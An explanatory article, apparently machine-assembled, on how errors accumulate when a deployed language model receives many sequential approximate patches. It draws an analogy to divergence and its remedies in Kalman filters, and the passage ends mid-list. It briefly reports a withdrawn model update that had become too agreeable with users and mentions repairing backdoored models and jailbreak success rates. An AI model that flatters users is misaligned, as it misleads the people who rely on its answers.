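# Drift of deployed models under many sequential approximate safety patches

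## Patches, stacked patches and the clean retrain

Drift under sequential patching is the gap between a model that its developer has patched many times and the model the developer would have got by retraining from scratch with every patch included. Each patch is approximate and builds on the last, so errors can persist and accumulate. Engineers have dealt with the same structure since the 1960s in recursive estimation, where a computer uses each new measurement to update an estimate, such as a spacecraft's position, without going back to the old measurements.

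A large language model is a neural network, a long sequence of arithmetic operations that takes in text and outputs probabilities for the next word. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights and, at each step through the training data, adjusts them slightly to make the correct next word more probable. The first stage, pretraining, uses an enormous body of text and accounts for most of the cost. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a small, chosen set of examples, turns the raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests.

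Facts and habits have no fixed location in a model's weights, and a single weight matrix supports many concepts at once. *AI Engram* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls this entanglement the central obstacle to changing one thing in a trained network while leaving the rest intact. It is also the main reason repairs are approximate.

### Three kinds of patch

A patch changes a trained model's weights to correct one fault without retraining the model. *Patcher* (2026), which covers repairing language models that contain hidden triggers, uses nearly the same definition. Developers can patch a model in three ways.

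An edit replaces a fact, for example when a model's training data ends before an election and it completes "The president of the United States is" with the wrong name. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain the standard technique, which treats a weight matrix in one of the early layers as a lookup table. The key is the pattern of internal activity that the words "United States" produce, and the value is what the matrix returns for that key. The technique searches for a value that makes the new name the most likely continuation. It then changes the matrix so that the key returns this new value, while keeping the values for a large set of other keys as close as possible to what they were.

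Unlearning removes the influence of chosen data from a model. Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, describe a technical blog site with its own language model, fine-tuned on its users' posts. Sometimes a user closes an account and asks the site to delete the posts, which then form the forget set, while the remaining training data is the retain set. Some of these requests have legal force, and Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, point to deletion rights in the EU's data protection regulation and in Californian law. The crudest unlearning method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse to make the forget set less probable. It has no natural stopping point, and running it too long also ruins the model's other abilities.

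A corrective fine-tune changes how a model tends to respond, for example by stopping a harmful kind of answer. On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, then the default model in ChatGPT, after training it to detect signs of mental distress and point people to real-world help. More than 170 mental health experts took part, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that unsatisfactory responses fell by 65 to 80%.

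Developers patch because a full retrain is slow and expensive. The costliest training runs now take hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, and Epoch AI (2026) puts the growth in training costs at 3.5 times a year. Vendors typically bring out a major version once or twice a year, as Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, observe, and in between, customers run models with known safety gaps. (Their own remedy is a short learned prefix in front of every input. It leaves the weights alone, so it adds no error to them and comes off as easily as it went on.)

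Outsiders can't easily tell how many patches commercial developers stack on a model. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list updates to GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 Instant between February and May 2026, mostly for tone and style, but OpenAI does not state there whether each update starts from the weights of the last one. The notes also record that in 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because the model had become too agreeable, and an o4-mini update because automated monitoring detected more content flags. Going back to earlier weights removes a bad patch completely, but also undoes whatever the patch had fixed. Researchers have tested much longer sequences of changes than any in those notes, with hundreds of deletion requests and thousands of edits to a single model.

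### The clean retrain and two other yardsticks

Write θ₀ for the weights of the original model, θₜ for the weights after t patches, and U for the patching procedure. Then

θₜ = U(θₜ₋₁, patchₜ)

In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) write sequential unlearning as a function U applied to the latest weights, θₜ₋₁, and the latest request. Liu and colleagues do the same for edits. Any fault already in θₜ₋₁ therefore enters the calculation of θₜ.

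The reference point for θₜ is the clean retrain, θ∗ₜ, which is the model produced by training from scratch on data and objectives that already include all t corrections. What it means to include a correction depends on the kind of patch.

- For unlearning, the developer deletes all t forget sets from the training data and runs the original training algorithm on the rest. This is the clearest case, since the data fully determine the target.
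- For edits, the developer trains on a corpus in which the new facts stand in place of the old ones. Here some judgement comes in. A real corpus written after an election would also mention the new cabinet, the new vice president and a hundred other things that nobody asked to edit.
- For corrective fine-tunes, the pretraining data stay as they were and the corrective examples go into the fine-tuning data from the start, mixed with everything else. The developer must still choose their proportions, so several models have an equal claim to be the clean retrain.

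Drift is the distance between θₜ and θ∗ₜ, in weights or in behaviour. Behaviour is usually the better choice, because swapping two units inside a network together with all their connections changes its weights but not what it computes. *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal* (Park, Shin and Woo, 2026) defines a retrained model for every round of unlearning and requires only that the patched model behave like it. *ICCU* (2026) adds the strict condition that the final behaviour should not depend on the order in which the requests arrived.

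Computing θ∗ₜ after each patch is infeasible for a large commercial model. Xu and colleagues instead fine-tune one copy of a model on invented forget and retain data, and another copy on the retain data alone. The second copy stands in for the clean retrain. Other methods estimate drift without a retrained copy.

Researchers also compare patched models with the original model and with the joint patch, which applies all t corrections to the original model in a single optimisation. Both references require far less compute than the clean retrain, but neither can replace it. A patched model may be close to one of the three and far from another.

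Liu and colleagues applied 10,000 factual edits to a Llama model with 8 billion weights. When two well-known methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, applied the edits one after another, edit success and general language ability both fell sharply after 2,000 edits. The joint patch still worked at 10,000. The facts and the model were the same, so the stacking caused the failure. Liu and colleagues then derive a sequential update that reproduces the joint patch at every step, apart from rounding errors. A model updated this way is at distance zero from the joint patch but can still differ from the clean retrain, because altering a few matrices does not have the same effect as training on a changed corpus. Drift therefore includes a part caused by stacking and a part that would remain even with a perfect joint patch.

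The original model is a good reference for everything the patches should leave alone. A clean retrain without one person's blog posts should do arithmetic as well as the original did, so a falling arithmetic score is a warning. The original is the wrong target for what the patches are meant to change, because a patch that did nothing would match it perfectly. Kwon and colleagues plot similarity to the original model on the horizontal axis and similarity to the retrained model on the vertical, so good unlearning falls in the top left corner.

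### How errors add up

Let eₜ be the drift after t patches. Two things contribute to it: the inherited error, already there before the latest patch, and the new error that the latest patch makes. In the simplest model

eₜ ≤ ρ·eₜ₋₁ + δ

where δ is the new error per patch and ρ is the factor by which a patch multiplies the inherited error. The inequality comes from a thought experiment. Give the same patch to the real model θₜ₋₁ and to a perfect one, θ∗ₜ₋₁. The two were eₜ₋₁ apart before the patch and are at most ρ·eₜ₋₁ apart after it. The perfect model has meanwhile missed its own target, θ∗ₜ, by at most δ, because the patch is approximate even under ideal conditions. The total distance cannot exceed the sum of the two.

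Starting from zero drift, the bound after t patches is δ·(1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρᵗ⁻¹). With δ = 1 it takes these values:

| Number of patches | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 50 | 209 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 100 | 2,610 |

At ρ = 0.9, each patch removes 10% of the inherited error, and drift levels off near 10 however many patches follow. At ρ = 1, none of the inherited error fades, so the errors add up. At ρ = 1.05, inherited error grows by 5% with each patch, and by the hundredth patch the single unit of error from the first has grown to about 125. After ten patches, drift in the three cases still differs by less than a factor of two, so an experiment with only a handful of patches can easily miss the difference between a model that is safe indefinitely and one that is heading for collapse.

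When to retrain depends largely on which ρ applies to each kind of patch. Making each patch more accurate lowers δ, which shrinks the whole curve in proportion, but only lowering ρ changes the curve's shape.

The recursion describes a worst case and assumes that ρ and δ stay constant. Errors can partly cancel. At ρ = 1, a hundred unit errors in unrelated directions add up to a distance of about 10, not 100. ρ and δ can also change between patches. Wuerkaixi and colleagues had a model unlearn five sets of data in turn and found that each round also partly erased the sets not yet unlearned. Unlearning those sets at the usual strength then overshot, and general ability fell further per round than when they started from the original model for each set. In the recursion, this corresponds to δ rising with the number of earlier patches.

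Park and colleagues give figures that show both patterns, from an image classifier that had to forget some of its classes in three rounds. They also retrained a model for each round, so the gaps measure real drift. With Selective Synaptic Dampening, a method that shrinks the weights most important to the forget set, accuracy on the remaining classes fell 8, then 23, then 39 percentage points below the retrained model. If each round had simply added 8 points, the gaps would have been 8, 16 and 24. Results in the last round varied by some 30 points between runs, so this only hints at a ρ above 1. With SalUn, which retrains only selected weights, the gap stayed between 4.6 and 5.7 points, so inherited error hardly mattered on that measure. But the SalUn model still recognised about 16% of the images from classes it was supposed to have forgotten in earlier rounds, while the retrained model recognised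 none. A method's ρ can therefore be small for the retained classes but larger for the forgotten ones.

Liu and colleagues derive worst-case bounds on how large edits can make the weights. The bound grows linearly with the number of edits when each edit ignores earlier ones, and logarithmically when each edit's calculation includes them. It does not grow with the number of edits for the sequential update that matches the joint patch. Linear growth corresponds to the ρ = 1 column of the table, but these bounds concern the original weights and do not directly measure the distance to a clean retrain.

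### The floor set by chance

The initial weights and the order of the training data are random, and a number called the seed determines both. A developer who runs the same training twice with different seeds gets two clean retrains that differ, even though neither has been patched.

Models trained in the same way from different random seeds can differ considerably. *PolyPythias* (2025), a set of fifty pretraining runs, shows that overall performance is largely stable from seed to seed. Individual predictions are less stable. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-word probabilities of such models at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The larger models' predictions became more similar late in training, while the smallest models' predictions ended about as different as they began.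 Safety behaviour also varies. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured the success rates of individual jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. These rates correlated at 0.98 between models from one pretraining run, and at only 0.81 between models that shared data and safety training but had different pretraining seeds.

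Only disagreement beyond what chance produces between clean retrains counts as drift. If two clean retrains disagree on 6 test questions in 100, and the patched model disagrees with a clean retrain on 9, the patches account for roughly 3. The formal definition of unlearning allows for chance by comparing probabilities across all possible runs. Zhang and colleagues require that, for any set S of possible weights, the probability that the patched model falls in S be at most e^ε times the probability that a retrained model does, plus a small ζ, and that the same hold with the two models exchanged. When ε and ζ are both zero, unlearning is exact and no test can distinguish the patched model from a retrained one.

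Patching also introduces randomness, possibly more than retraining does. In *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) trained 75 image classifiers per task that differed only in the seed, then unlearned the same classes from each one ten times. The outcome usually depended more on the starting classifier than on the randomness of the unlearning, and retrained models usually varied less than patched ones. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025), a study of how the order of earlier training changes the result of unlearning, reports that small differences between starting points can also widen during a single unlearning pass, based on repeated runs on a small language model. In *SUPREME* (2026), a comparison of image unlearning methods over ten seeds, one method's accuracy on the forget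 set differed from the retrained model's by 49 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 34, so a single run of that method could have suggested a modest gap or a near-total failure.

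## Why recursive estimators diverge and how engineers correct them

Error builds up in a recursive estimator much as drift does in a patched model. The reasons for failure are unusually clear in the Kalman filter, the standard recursive estimator in navigation, because anyone who knows the true system can calculate how much error each update inherits and how much it adds.

### The Kalman filter

Suppose an engineer wants to know a fixed quantity, starts from a guess of 0, and puts the variance of that guess at 1. (Variance is the average squared error. Its square root, the standard deviation, is the typical size of an error.) An instrument then gives a reading z whose noise also has variance 1. The guess and the reading are equally reliable, so the best estimate lies halfway between them and has variance 1/2. A second reading is only half as reliable as this new estimate, so it moves the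 estimate by a third of the difference. In general, with P for the variance of the estimate x̂ and R for the variance of the noise,

K = P / (P + R)

new x̂ = x̂ + K·(z − x̂)

new P = (1 − K)·P

K is the gain, the weight of new data against the present estimate.

The full filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, does the same for a whole list of unknowns that change over time. For a spacecraft, the list x might hold three coordinates of position and three of velocity. The engineer supplies a matrix Φ that moves x forward by one time step, and a matrix H that gives the reading to expect from a given x. Real motion also includes random disturbances, the process noise, with covariance Q. Hagar (1973), in *Model Error Compensation Techniques for Linear Filtering*, derives the five steps that the filter repeats for each reading:

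1. Move the estimate forward: x̂⁻ = Φx̂
2. Move the covariance forward: P⁻ = ΦPΦᵀ + Q
3. Compute the gain: K = P⁻Hᵀ(HP⁻Hᵀ + R)⁻¹
4. Correct the estimate: x̂ = x̂⁻ + K(z − Hx̂⁻)
5. Reduce the covariance: P = (I − KH)P⁻

P is now a matrix. Its diagonal holds the variance of each unknown, and the other entries describe how the errors in two unknowns vary together. The filter uses those entries to correct the velocity estimate from a position reading.

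If the model is right, no other linear, unbiased estimator has a smaller error variance. But the readings appear only in step 4, so the covariance and the gain depend only on Φ, H, Q, R and the starting value of P. An engineer with a linear model could compute both for the whole flight before launch. The reported uncertainty therefore comes from the model, and it shrinks as computed even when the readings differ widely from what the estimate predicts.

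When the unknown is fixed, Φ is the identity matrix, Q is zero, and the Kalman filter becomes recursive least squares. Steps 1 and 2 then change nothing, and step 5 is equivalent to

new P⁻¹ = P⁻¹ + HᵀR⁻¹H

The inverse of the covariance measures information, and each reading adds a term to it. Since a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, recursive least squares gives the same answer for any order of readings, and the same answer as a single least-squares fit to all the readings and the first guess. The engineer can discard old readings because x̂ and P contain everything from them that affects later updates. Some methods for editing language models perform exactly this calculation on a weight matrix.

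The equations above are linear, but orbits are curved. Engineers usually handle this with the extended Kalman filter, which replaces the curved equations with their tangent at the current estimate and takes a new tangent after every reading. An error in the estimate then makes the next update start from the wrong place and use the wrong tangent. Hagar warns that this alone can make the estimate diverge when deviations are large. The result also no longer exactly matches that of a single fit, and the order of the readings can affect it.

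### Divergence in orbit determination

Engineers had problems with the Kalman filter within a few years of Kalman's paper. At Hughes Aircraft, Holick analysed how rounding errors affect position and velocity estimates in midcourse navigation (*Effect of Accuracy Limitations in the Airborne Digital Computer on the Convergence*, 1963). Republic Aviation then spent a year studying the filter's stability in orbit determination for NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center (Sherman, *Study to Investigate the Stability in Orbit Determination*, 1965).

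By 1967 the problem was known as divergence. Jazwinski and Bailie (1967), in *Adaptive Filtering*, describe it as growth in the residuals, the differences between the readings and the filter's predictions, and credit Stanley Schmidt with the first work on divergence caused by modelling errors. Schlee, Standish and Toda published *Divergence in the Kalman Filter* the same year. Jazwinski, Schmidt and colleagues (1968), in *Suboptimal Filtering Part 3*, cite that paper on divergence problems with space-vehicle trajectories and on ways to control them.

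Precise instruments and a slightly wrong model together cause the divergence. A coasting spacecraft meets few random disturbances, so the engineer sets Q near zero. Precise readings then shrink the covariance quickly. The gain falls with it, later readings hardly change the estimate, and the small error in the model makes the estimate drift from the true orbit. While the covariance is still large, the same error does little harm because each reading corrects the estimate. Better instruments can therefore make the filter diverge sooner. Jazwinski and Bailie remark that the optimal filter often fails in orbit determination.

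Jazwinski and colleagues reproduced the failure in a simulation of a craft that climbs straight up from 8 to 34 earth radii and falls back to 26. The filter's value for the earth's gravity was off by 0.015 in 19.9, less than one part in a thousand. The filter received a distance reading every tenth of an hour, except from hour 40 to hour 60. The position error grew very quickly, and the ratio of actual to reported error rose almost exponentially.

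Rounding can produce the same result with a perfect model. Suppose the variance is 1 and a very precise reading arrives, with noise variance 0.00000001. The gain should be just under 1, but a computer that keeps seven significant digits rounds it to exactly 1. Step 5 then returns a variance of exactly zero. If Q is also zero, every later gain is zero and later readings have no effect. With several unknowns, rounding can make a computed variance negative. Square-root filters prevent this by storing a matrix S with P = SSᵀ, since a product of that form can't have a negative diagonal. In their standard textbook *Optimal Filtering* (1979), Anderson and Moore nevertheless attribute divergence more to modelling errors than to computational ones.

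### A constant that moves

Anderson and Moore illustrate divergence with a filter that estimates a single constant when the true value is moving. Suppose the first guess is 0 with variance 1, the readings have noise variance 1, and the true value starts at 0 and rises by 0.1 at every step. The filter is recursive least squares with one unknown, so after n readings its estimate is their sum divided by n + 1, because the first guess counts as one more reading of 0. Without noise, the readings are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on, which sum to 0.05·n·(n + 1). The estimate is then 0.05·n while the true value is 0.1·n, so the error is 0.05·n and grows without limit.

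| Step | Error without noise | Reported standard deviation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.125 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.048 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

Up to the seventh step, the error stays within the reported uncertainty. By the hundredth, the error is fifty times the reported standard deviation, and a new reading corrects only 1% of it.

The connection with patching lies in the error recursion. If the error was e after the last reading, the truth moves and makes it e + 0.1, and the next reading leaves

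new e = (1 − K)·(e + 0.1)

This has the form ρ·e + δ, with ρ = 1 − K and δ = 0.1·(1 − K). The first reading halves the inherited error, but the hundredth removes only 1% of it. The routine shrinking of the filter's covariance alone raises ρ from 0.5 to almost 1. If K stayed constant, the error would level off at 0.1·(1 − K)/K.

Price (1968), in *An analysis of the divergence problem in the Kalman filter*, derives the corresponding recursion for the actual error covariance of a filter with many unknowns and a faulty model. Whether the covariance stays bounded depends on how inherited error dies away and on whether the new error entering at each step is bounded. In the scalar case, the covariance stays bounded if ρ stays below some fixed number less than 1 and δ is bounded. The filter for the moving constant has a bounded δ, but its ρ rises towards 1, so inherited error fades too slowly and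 the total grows without limit.

Definitions of "divergence" vary. Anderson and Moore say a filter diverges when its reported covariance stays bounded while the actual error becomes very large by comparison, or unbounded. *Decision-directed adaptive recursive estimators* (Nahi and Schaefer, 1972) requires only that the reported covariance and the actual error be inconsistent. *Divergence of the Kalman filter* (Fitzgerald, 1971) demonstrates "true" and "apparent" divergence on a scalar system. As these terms are usually used, the error grows without limit in true divergence and settles well above the reported level in apparent divergence. The table above shows true divergence.

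### Remedies and their side effects

Nearly every remedy stops the gain from reaching zero. The next table shows how several of them perform on the moving constant. "Lag" is the error without noise, and "random error" is the standard deviation of the error that noisy readings add.

| Filter | Gain | Lag | Random error | Reported standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy, after 100 steps | 0.01 | 5.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
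| Process noise of variance 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Variance × 1.1 before each reading | 0.09 | 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Average of the last 20 readings | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Variance back to 1 every 20 steps | 0.5 to 0.05 | 0.4 to 1.05 | 0.5 to 0.2 | 0.7 to 0.2 |

#### Process noise

The simplest change is to set Q above zero, as though the unknown also made random jumps. With Q = 0.1, the variance rises by 0.1 before each reading and falls again after it, and the two movements soon balance. Hagar gives the gain at which they do. With f = Q/R and s = √(1 + 4/f),

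K = (1 + s) / (1 + s + 2/f)

For f = 0.1 this is 0.27, and the lag settles at 0.1·0.73/0.27, also 0.27. The two numbers agree only because the step and the assumed variance are both 0.1. Lag and random error combine to a typical error of 0.48, just below the reported 0.52, so the filter's stated uncertainty is realistic again. However, the estimate is noisier. If the quantity had been constant, the plain filter's random error would have fallen to 0.10 by step 100, while this filter's would have stayed at 0.40 indefinitely.

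Process noise bounds the lag only while the model's error is bounded. In Hagar's example, a spacecraft is approaching another, and the filter assumes a constant closing speed when the speed is actually changing at an increasing rate. The lag is proportional to the movement per step, so if that movement keeps growing, the lag does too under any fixed gain. Hagar concludes that process noise only delays divergence in this case. Fitzgerald likewise finds that increasing the process noise may or may not fix the problem.

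How much to add is hard to decide in advance. *Modeling Errors in Kalman Filters* (Nishimura, 1970) compares the computed, the actual and the best possible covariance. If the engineer sets the starting variance and both noise variances at or above their true values, the computed covariance is an upper bound on the actual one. However, the theorem requires Φ and H to be correct, and in a diverging filter Φ is often wrong. Setting the variances too high also reduces accuracy. When Nishimura set the starting variance of a spacecraft's speed ten times too high, the actual variance of its position was considerably higher than the optimum.

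Jazwinski and Bailie calculate the process noise variance, Q, from the readings. Their rule compares the latest squared residual with its expected value under zero process noise and scales any excess to give Q. If there is no excess, Q is zero. One wild reading can make Q far too large, so they set an upper limit and expect later readings to bring the variance down again. Averaging many residuals would be statistically safer, but it would cover more of the orbit and so include more of the model's error. They also reject estimating a single Q from all past data, because the estimate would settle at a constant and the residuals would start to grow again. The journal paper *Adaptive filtering* (Jazwinski, 1969) presents adaptive filtering as a way to prevent divergence in orbit determination.

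#### Covariance inflation and forgetting

Covariance inflation multiplies the variance by a fixed factor before each reading. With a factor of 1.1, the gain settles at 1 − 1/1.1, or 0.09, and the lag settles at 1.0. The error no longer grows, but it is more than three times the reported standard deviation of 0.30, so true divergence has become apparent divergence. The small factor, rather than the method, causes this weak result, since a factor of 1.37 would give the same gain as the process noise did.

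Inflating the variance has the same effect as gradually forgetting old readings. If engineers inflate the variance by 10% at each step, the weight of every old reading is multiplied by 1/1.1, or about 0.91, each time. They call this number the forgetting factor. Hagar shows that two methods from the literature, scaling the covariance and discounting readings exponentially by age, lead to the same equations.

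Forgetting has a side effect called windup. Old information fades at a fixed rate whether or not new information replaces it. Suppose the inflated filter gets no readings for 100 steps. Its variance grows by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰, from 0.09 to about 1,250, and the gain at the next reading is 0.999, so the new estimate depends almost entirely on one noisy reading. With process noise instead of forgetting, the variance grows by only 0.1 a step over the same gap, to about 10.

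When a filter estimates many unknowns, windup can occur even while data keep arriving. For example, hours of straight flight provide no information about how an aircraft responds to its rudder. The variance of the filter's estimate of that response grows exponentially during this time, and the first turn can throw the estimate far off. Engineers guard against this by capping the covariance or by forgetting only in directions where new data arrive.

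#### Inflation in weather forecasting

Forecasts of weather and ocean currents can involve millions of unknowns, too many for a full covariance matrix. An ensemble Kalman filter runs a moderate number of copies of the forecast from slightly different starting points and estimates the covariance from the spread among them.

Small ensembles tend to understate uncertainty for two reasons. First, fifty copies can differ in at most 49 independent directions, so the computed variance is zero in every other direction and no observation can correct the forecast there. Second, random error in the ensemble's variance makes the variance computed after an update too low on average, even if it was right on average before. Suppose the true variance before an observation and the noise variance are both 1, and the ensemble's variance is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. After the update, the filter computes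 a variance of 0.33 or 0.60, which averages 0.47. The actual error variance averages 0.54 because the gain was wrong in both cases. The next update starts from the understated variance.

Forecasters therefore routinely inflate the ensemble covariance, often by the same amount at every step. In *Nonlinear stability of the ensemble Kalman filter with adaptive covariance inflation*, Tong, Majda and Kelly (2015) report that constant inflation tends to improve accuracy but doesn't rule out a worse failure called catastrophic filter divergence, in which the estimates grow to the largest numbers the computer can hold while the real system stays within ordinary limits. The filter's correction step plays a crucial part in this failure, since it can magnify a small error in an observed quantity and pass it on to unobserved quantities. An unstable forecasting program alone isn't enough to explain the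 divergence.

Their remedy adds λ to the variance in every direction, where

λ = c·Θ·(1 + Ξ) if Θ > M₁ or Ξ > M₂, and λ = 0 otherwise

Θ is the typical distance between the copies' predictions and the observation. Ξ is the size of the computed covariance between observed and unobserved quantities, and errors spread through this covariance. M₁ and M₂ are fixed thresholds, and c is a positive constant. As long as both statistics stay below their thresholds, the filter is an ordinary ensemble filter.

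Tong and colleagues prove that the ensemble then stays bounded, provided the real system dissipates energy. In their simulations, catastrophic divergence disappeared, even with a crude integration scheme that had made the standard filters useless, and accuracy was at least as good as before. The proof guarantees only that the estimates remain finite, so the evidence for their accuracy comes from the simulations.

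#### Limited memory

A filter can also drop old readings altogether. In the scalar example, an average of the last 20 readings lags by 0.95. For many unknowns, Jazwinski and colleagues exploit the fact that information adds up, and subtract the part they no longer want:

P_recent⁻¹ = P_all⁻¹ − P_old⁻¹

P_all is the covariance given all readings, and P_old is the covariance for the present moment given only the old readings. A similar subtraction corrects the estimate. The derivation holds only for a system without process noise. Applying the method after every reading would require running two ordinary Kalman filters in parallel, and both would diverge. Jazwinski and colleagues therefore discard readings in batches of N and restart the filter from the result, so its memory varies between N and 2N readings.

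They tested this with N = 10 on the climbing spacecraft. The errors now looked random and stayed within about two standard deviations of the measurement noise. The ratio of actual to reported error stayed below 3, except for the velocity at hour 60, just after the gap in the data. An hour later the filter discarded the readings from before the gap, which removed that error. Within every batch, however, the ratio climbed until the next discard because the model still had the wrong value for gravity. A shorter memory would reduce this growth but leave fewer readings for determining position and velocity.

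#### Covariance reset

A covariance reset returns P to a large value and keeps the estimate. Suppose the engineer resets the variance to 1 at step 100, when the error is 5. The gain jumps to 0.5, and the next reading cuts the error to 2.55. After nine readings the error is down to 0.95. It then grows again because the model still assumes the true value is constant, and a hundred steps after the reset it is back at 5.05. Resetting every 20 steps keeps the error between 0.4 and 1.05. However, just after each reset a single noisy reading can move the estimate a long way, and in a system with many unknowns a full reset also discards well-founded confidence.

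#### Tests on prediction errors

Resets and extra process noise work best when there is a sign that the filter needs them. Anderson and Moore's main indicator is the sequence of prediction errors z − Hx̂⁻. In a filter that is working correctly, these errors average zero, have variance HP⁻Hᵀ + R, and are uncorrelated over time. A gain near zero can also suggest divergence, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

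In the scalar example, the prediction error at step n averages 0.05·n + 0.05. At step 20 this is 1.05, about one standard deviation of a single prediction error, which is too small to raise an alarm on its own. The ten prediction errors from step 11 to step 20 average 0.83, which is 2.5 standard deviations from zero for a mean of ten. A test on averages could therefore catch the fault at around step 20, when the lag is 1, long before it reaches 5. However, the test can't detect an error that doesn't affect any reading, however large it grows, because that error never appears in the prediction errors.

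None of these measures repairs the model. In the scalar example, an engineer can easily repair it by estimating the movement per step as a second unknown along with the position, and the lag then shrinks to zero. Jazwinski and colleagues likewise say that a more accurate orbit in their simulation would have required estimating the gravity error itself. Such additions multiply the computation, and the engineer has to know which unknown is missing.

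### What carries over to patched models

The error recursion also applies to patched networks, but most of the filter's uncertainty tracking does not. A patched network's weights correspond to x̂, but it usually has nothing that corresponds to P. For a model with 8 billion weights, a full covariance matrix would have 64 billion billion entries. Filter divergence in the strict sense means that the actual error is inconsistent with the reported uncertainty, so it can't occur when no uncertainty is reported. The error itself can still grow, and the network has no built-in estimate of it, not even an over-optimistic one.

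Patched networks also typically fail in the opposite way from filters. A diverging filter has a gain close to zero, so old data outweigh new. A patch to a network normally runs until it has fixed its own fault, however many patches came before, and the network loses earlier corrections unless the method protects them. The SalUn classifier, which still recognised 16% of the images it should have forgotten in earlier rounds, fits this pattern.

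Covariance inflation would make that worse, because it gives new corrections more weight than old ones. At an inflation factor of 1.1, a correction made fifty patches ago would keep less than 1% of its original weight. This is right for tracking a spacecraft, because old readings describe where the craft used to be, but a deletion request from last year is as binding as one from today. Reducing the weight of old corrections is suitable only when later ones replace them, as when an edit naming a new president replaces one naming the previous president.

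Every reading in the scalar Kalman filter example measures the same unknown, so it corrects inherited error along with the latest movement, which is why ρ = 1 − K is below 1. Most patches lack this advantage. An edit about a president, for example, contains no information about damage that earlier edits did to the model's arithmetic. That damage fades only if the patch also uses data relevant to it, for instance by training on part of the retain set.

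Tests on prediction errors are easier to apply to patched models. After every patch, a developer can test the model on a fixed set of questions covering earlier corrections and general abilities. A slow decline that looks like chance after one patch may be clear in the average over ten. As with estimators, these tests miss errors in what they don't measure, and this problem is larger for a language model because its possible behaviours far outnumber any set of questions.

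Of these estimators, the extended Kalman filter is most like a patched network, because it also makes each approximate correction at a point that earlier approximations have shifted. An engineer who still has the readings can refit them all at once, which removes the errors caused by wrong tangents. Refitting would not help with the moving constant, because recursive least squares already equals the single fit. A fresh fit of a constant to the first guess and all 100 readings would again miss the truth by exactly 5. Similarly, a clean retrain removes the errors of stacked approximate patches, but the retrained model will still have any faults that come from the training data or objectives.

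Resetting a covariance differs from retraining a model, although both can look like a fresh start. A covariance reset keeps the estimate but discards the confidence in it. For a network, the nearest equivalent is to keep the patched weights and let the next corrective data change them more than usual. Inherited error then remains until some of those data happen to bear on it. Retraining discards the estimate and fits a new one to stored data, which a recursive estimator is designed not to need.

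## Sequential knowledge edits

Knowledge edits are the patches that most closely resemble a recursive estimator. The standard methods solve a least-squares problem on a weight matrix, so the effect of earlier edits on the next one can be derived mathematically. Researchers have also tested sequences of 10,000 or more edits. When applied to the same facts, some editing methods ruin a model within a few hundred edits, while others keep it working through the whole sequence.

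### How an edit is computed

Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward network, which consists of two matrices with a simple nonlinear step between them. The second matrix, W, is the lookup table that editors change. The first matrix computes the key k, and W returns the value v = Wk. Locate-then-edit methods find the layers that most influence a factual answer and change W in those layers. Meng, Bau and colleagues began this line of work with ROME (2022), which edits one fact at a time, and MEMIT (2023), which inserts thousands of facts at once.

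To insert t facts, MEMIT stacks their keys as the columns of a matrix K and the values they should return as the columns of V. A third matrix, K₀, holds keys collected from ordinary text and stands for everything the model should keep. The method then chooses the change Δ to the original matrix W₀ that minimises

λ₁·‖(W₀ + Δ)K − V‖² + λ₂·‖ΔK₀‖²

The first term measures how badly the new matrix stores the new pairs, and the second how much it disturbs the old ones. Liu and colleagues show that other editors are extreme cases of this objective. A very large λ₁ gives ROME, which stores new pairs exactly. A very large λ₂ gives AlphaEdit, which only allows changes in directions that the old keys don't use. The minimum is at

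Δ = λ₁RKᵀ(λ₁KKᵀ + λ₂K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹, with R = V − W₀K

Each column of R is a residual, the difference between the target value and the value W₀ returns. This Δ is the joint patch for all t facts.

A single edit closes only part of the gap between a layer's current output and the target output. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives this fraction as E/(1 + E) for MEMIT with λ₁ = 1, where E = kᵀ(λ₂K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹k. E is large when the key k points in a direction rare in ordinary text, and small when many old keys are close to it. Some facts are therefore harder to edit than others, even in an unpatched model.

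### Three rules for the next edit

Facts usually arrive one at a time. Let Δⱼ be the total change after j edits, and let k and r be the key and residual of the next one. Start from A₀ = λ₂K₀K₀ᵀ and add a term for each edit:

Aⱼ₊₁ = Aⱼ + λ₁kkᵀ

Liu and colleagues compare three ways to continue.

- History-agnostic: Δⱼ₊₁ = Δⱼ + λ₁r kᵀ(A₀ + λ₁kkᵀ)⁻¹. The editor protects the old keys in K₀ but ignores all earlier edits.
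- History-regularised: Δⱼ₊₁ = Δⱼ + λ₁r kᵀAⱼ₊₁⁻¹. The editor also protects the keys of earlier edits.
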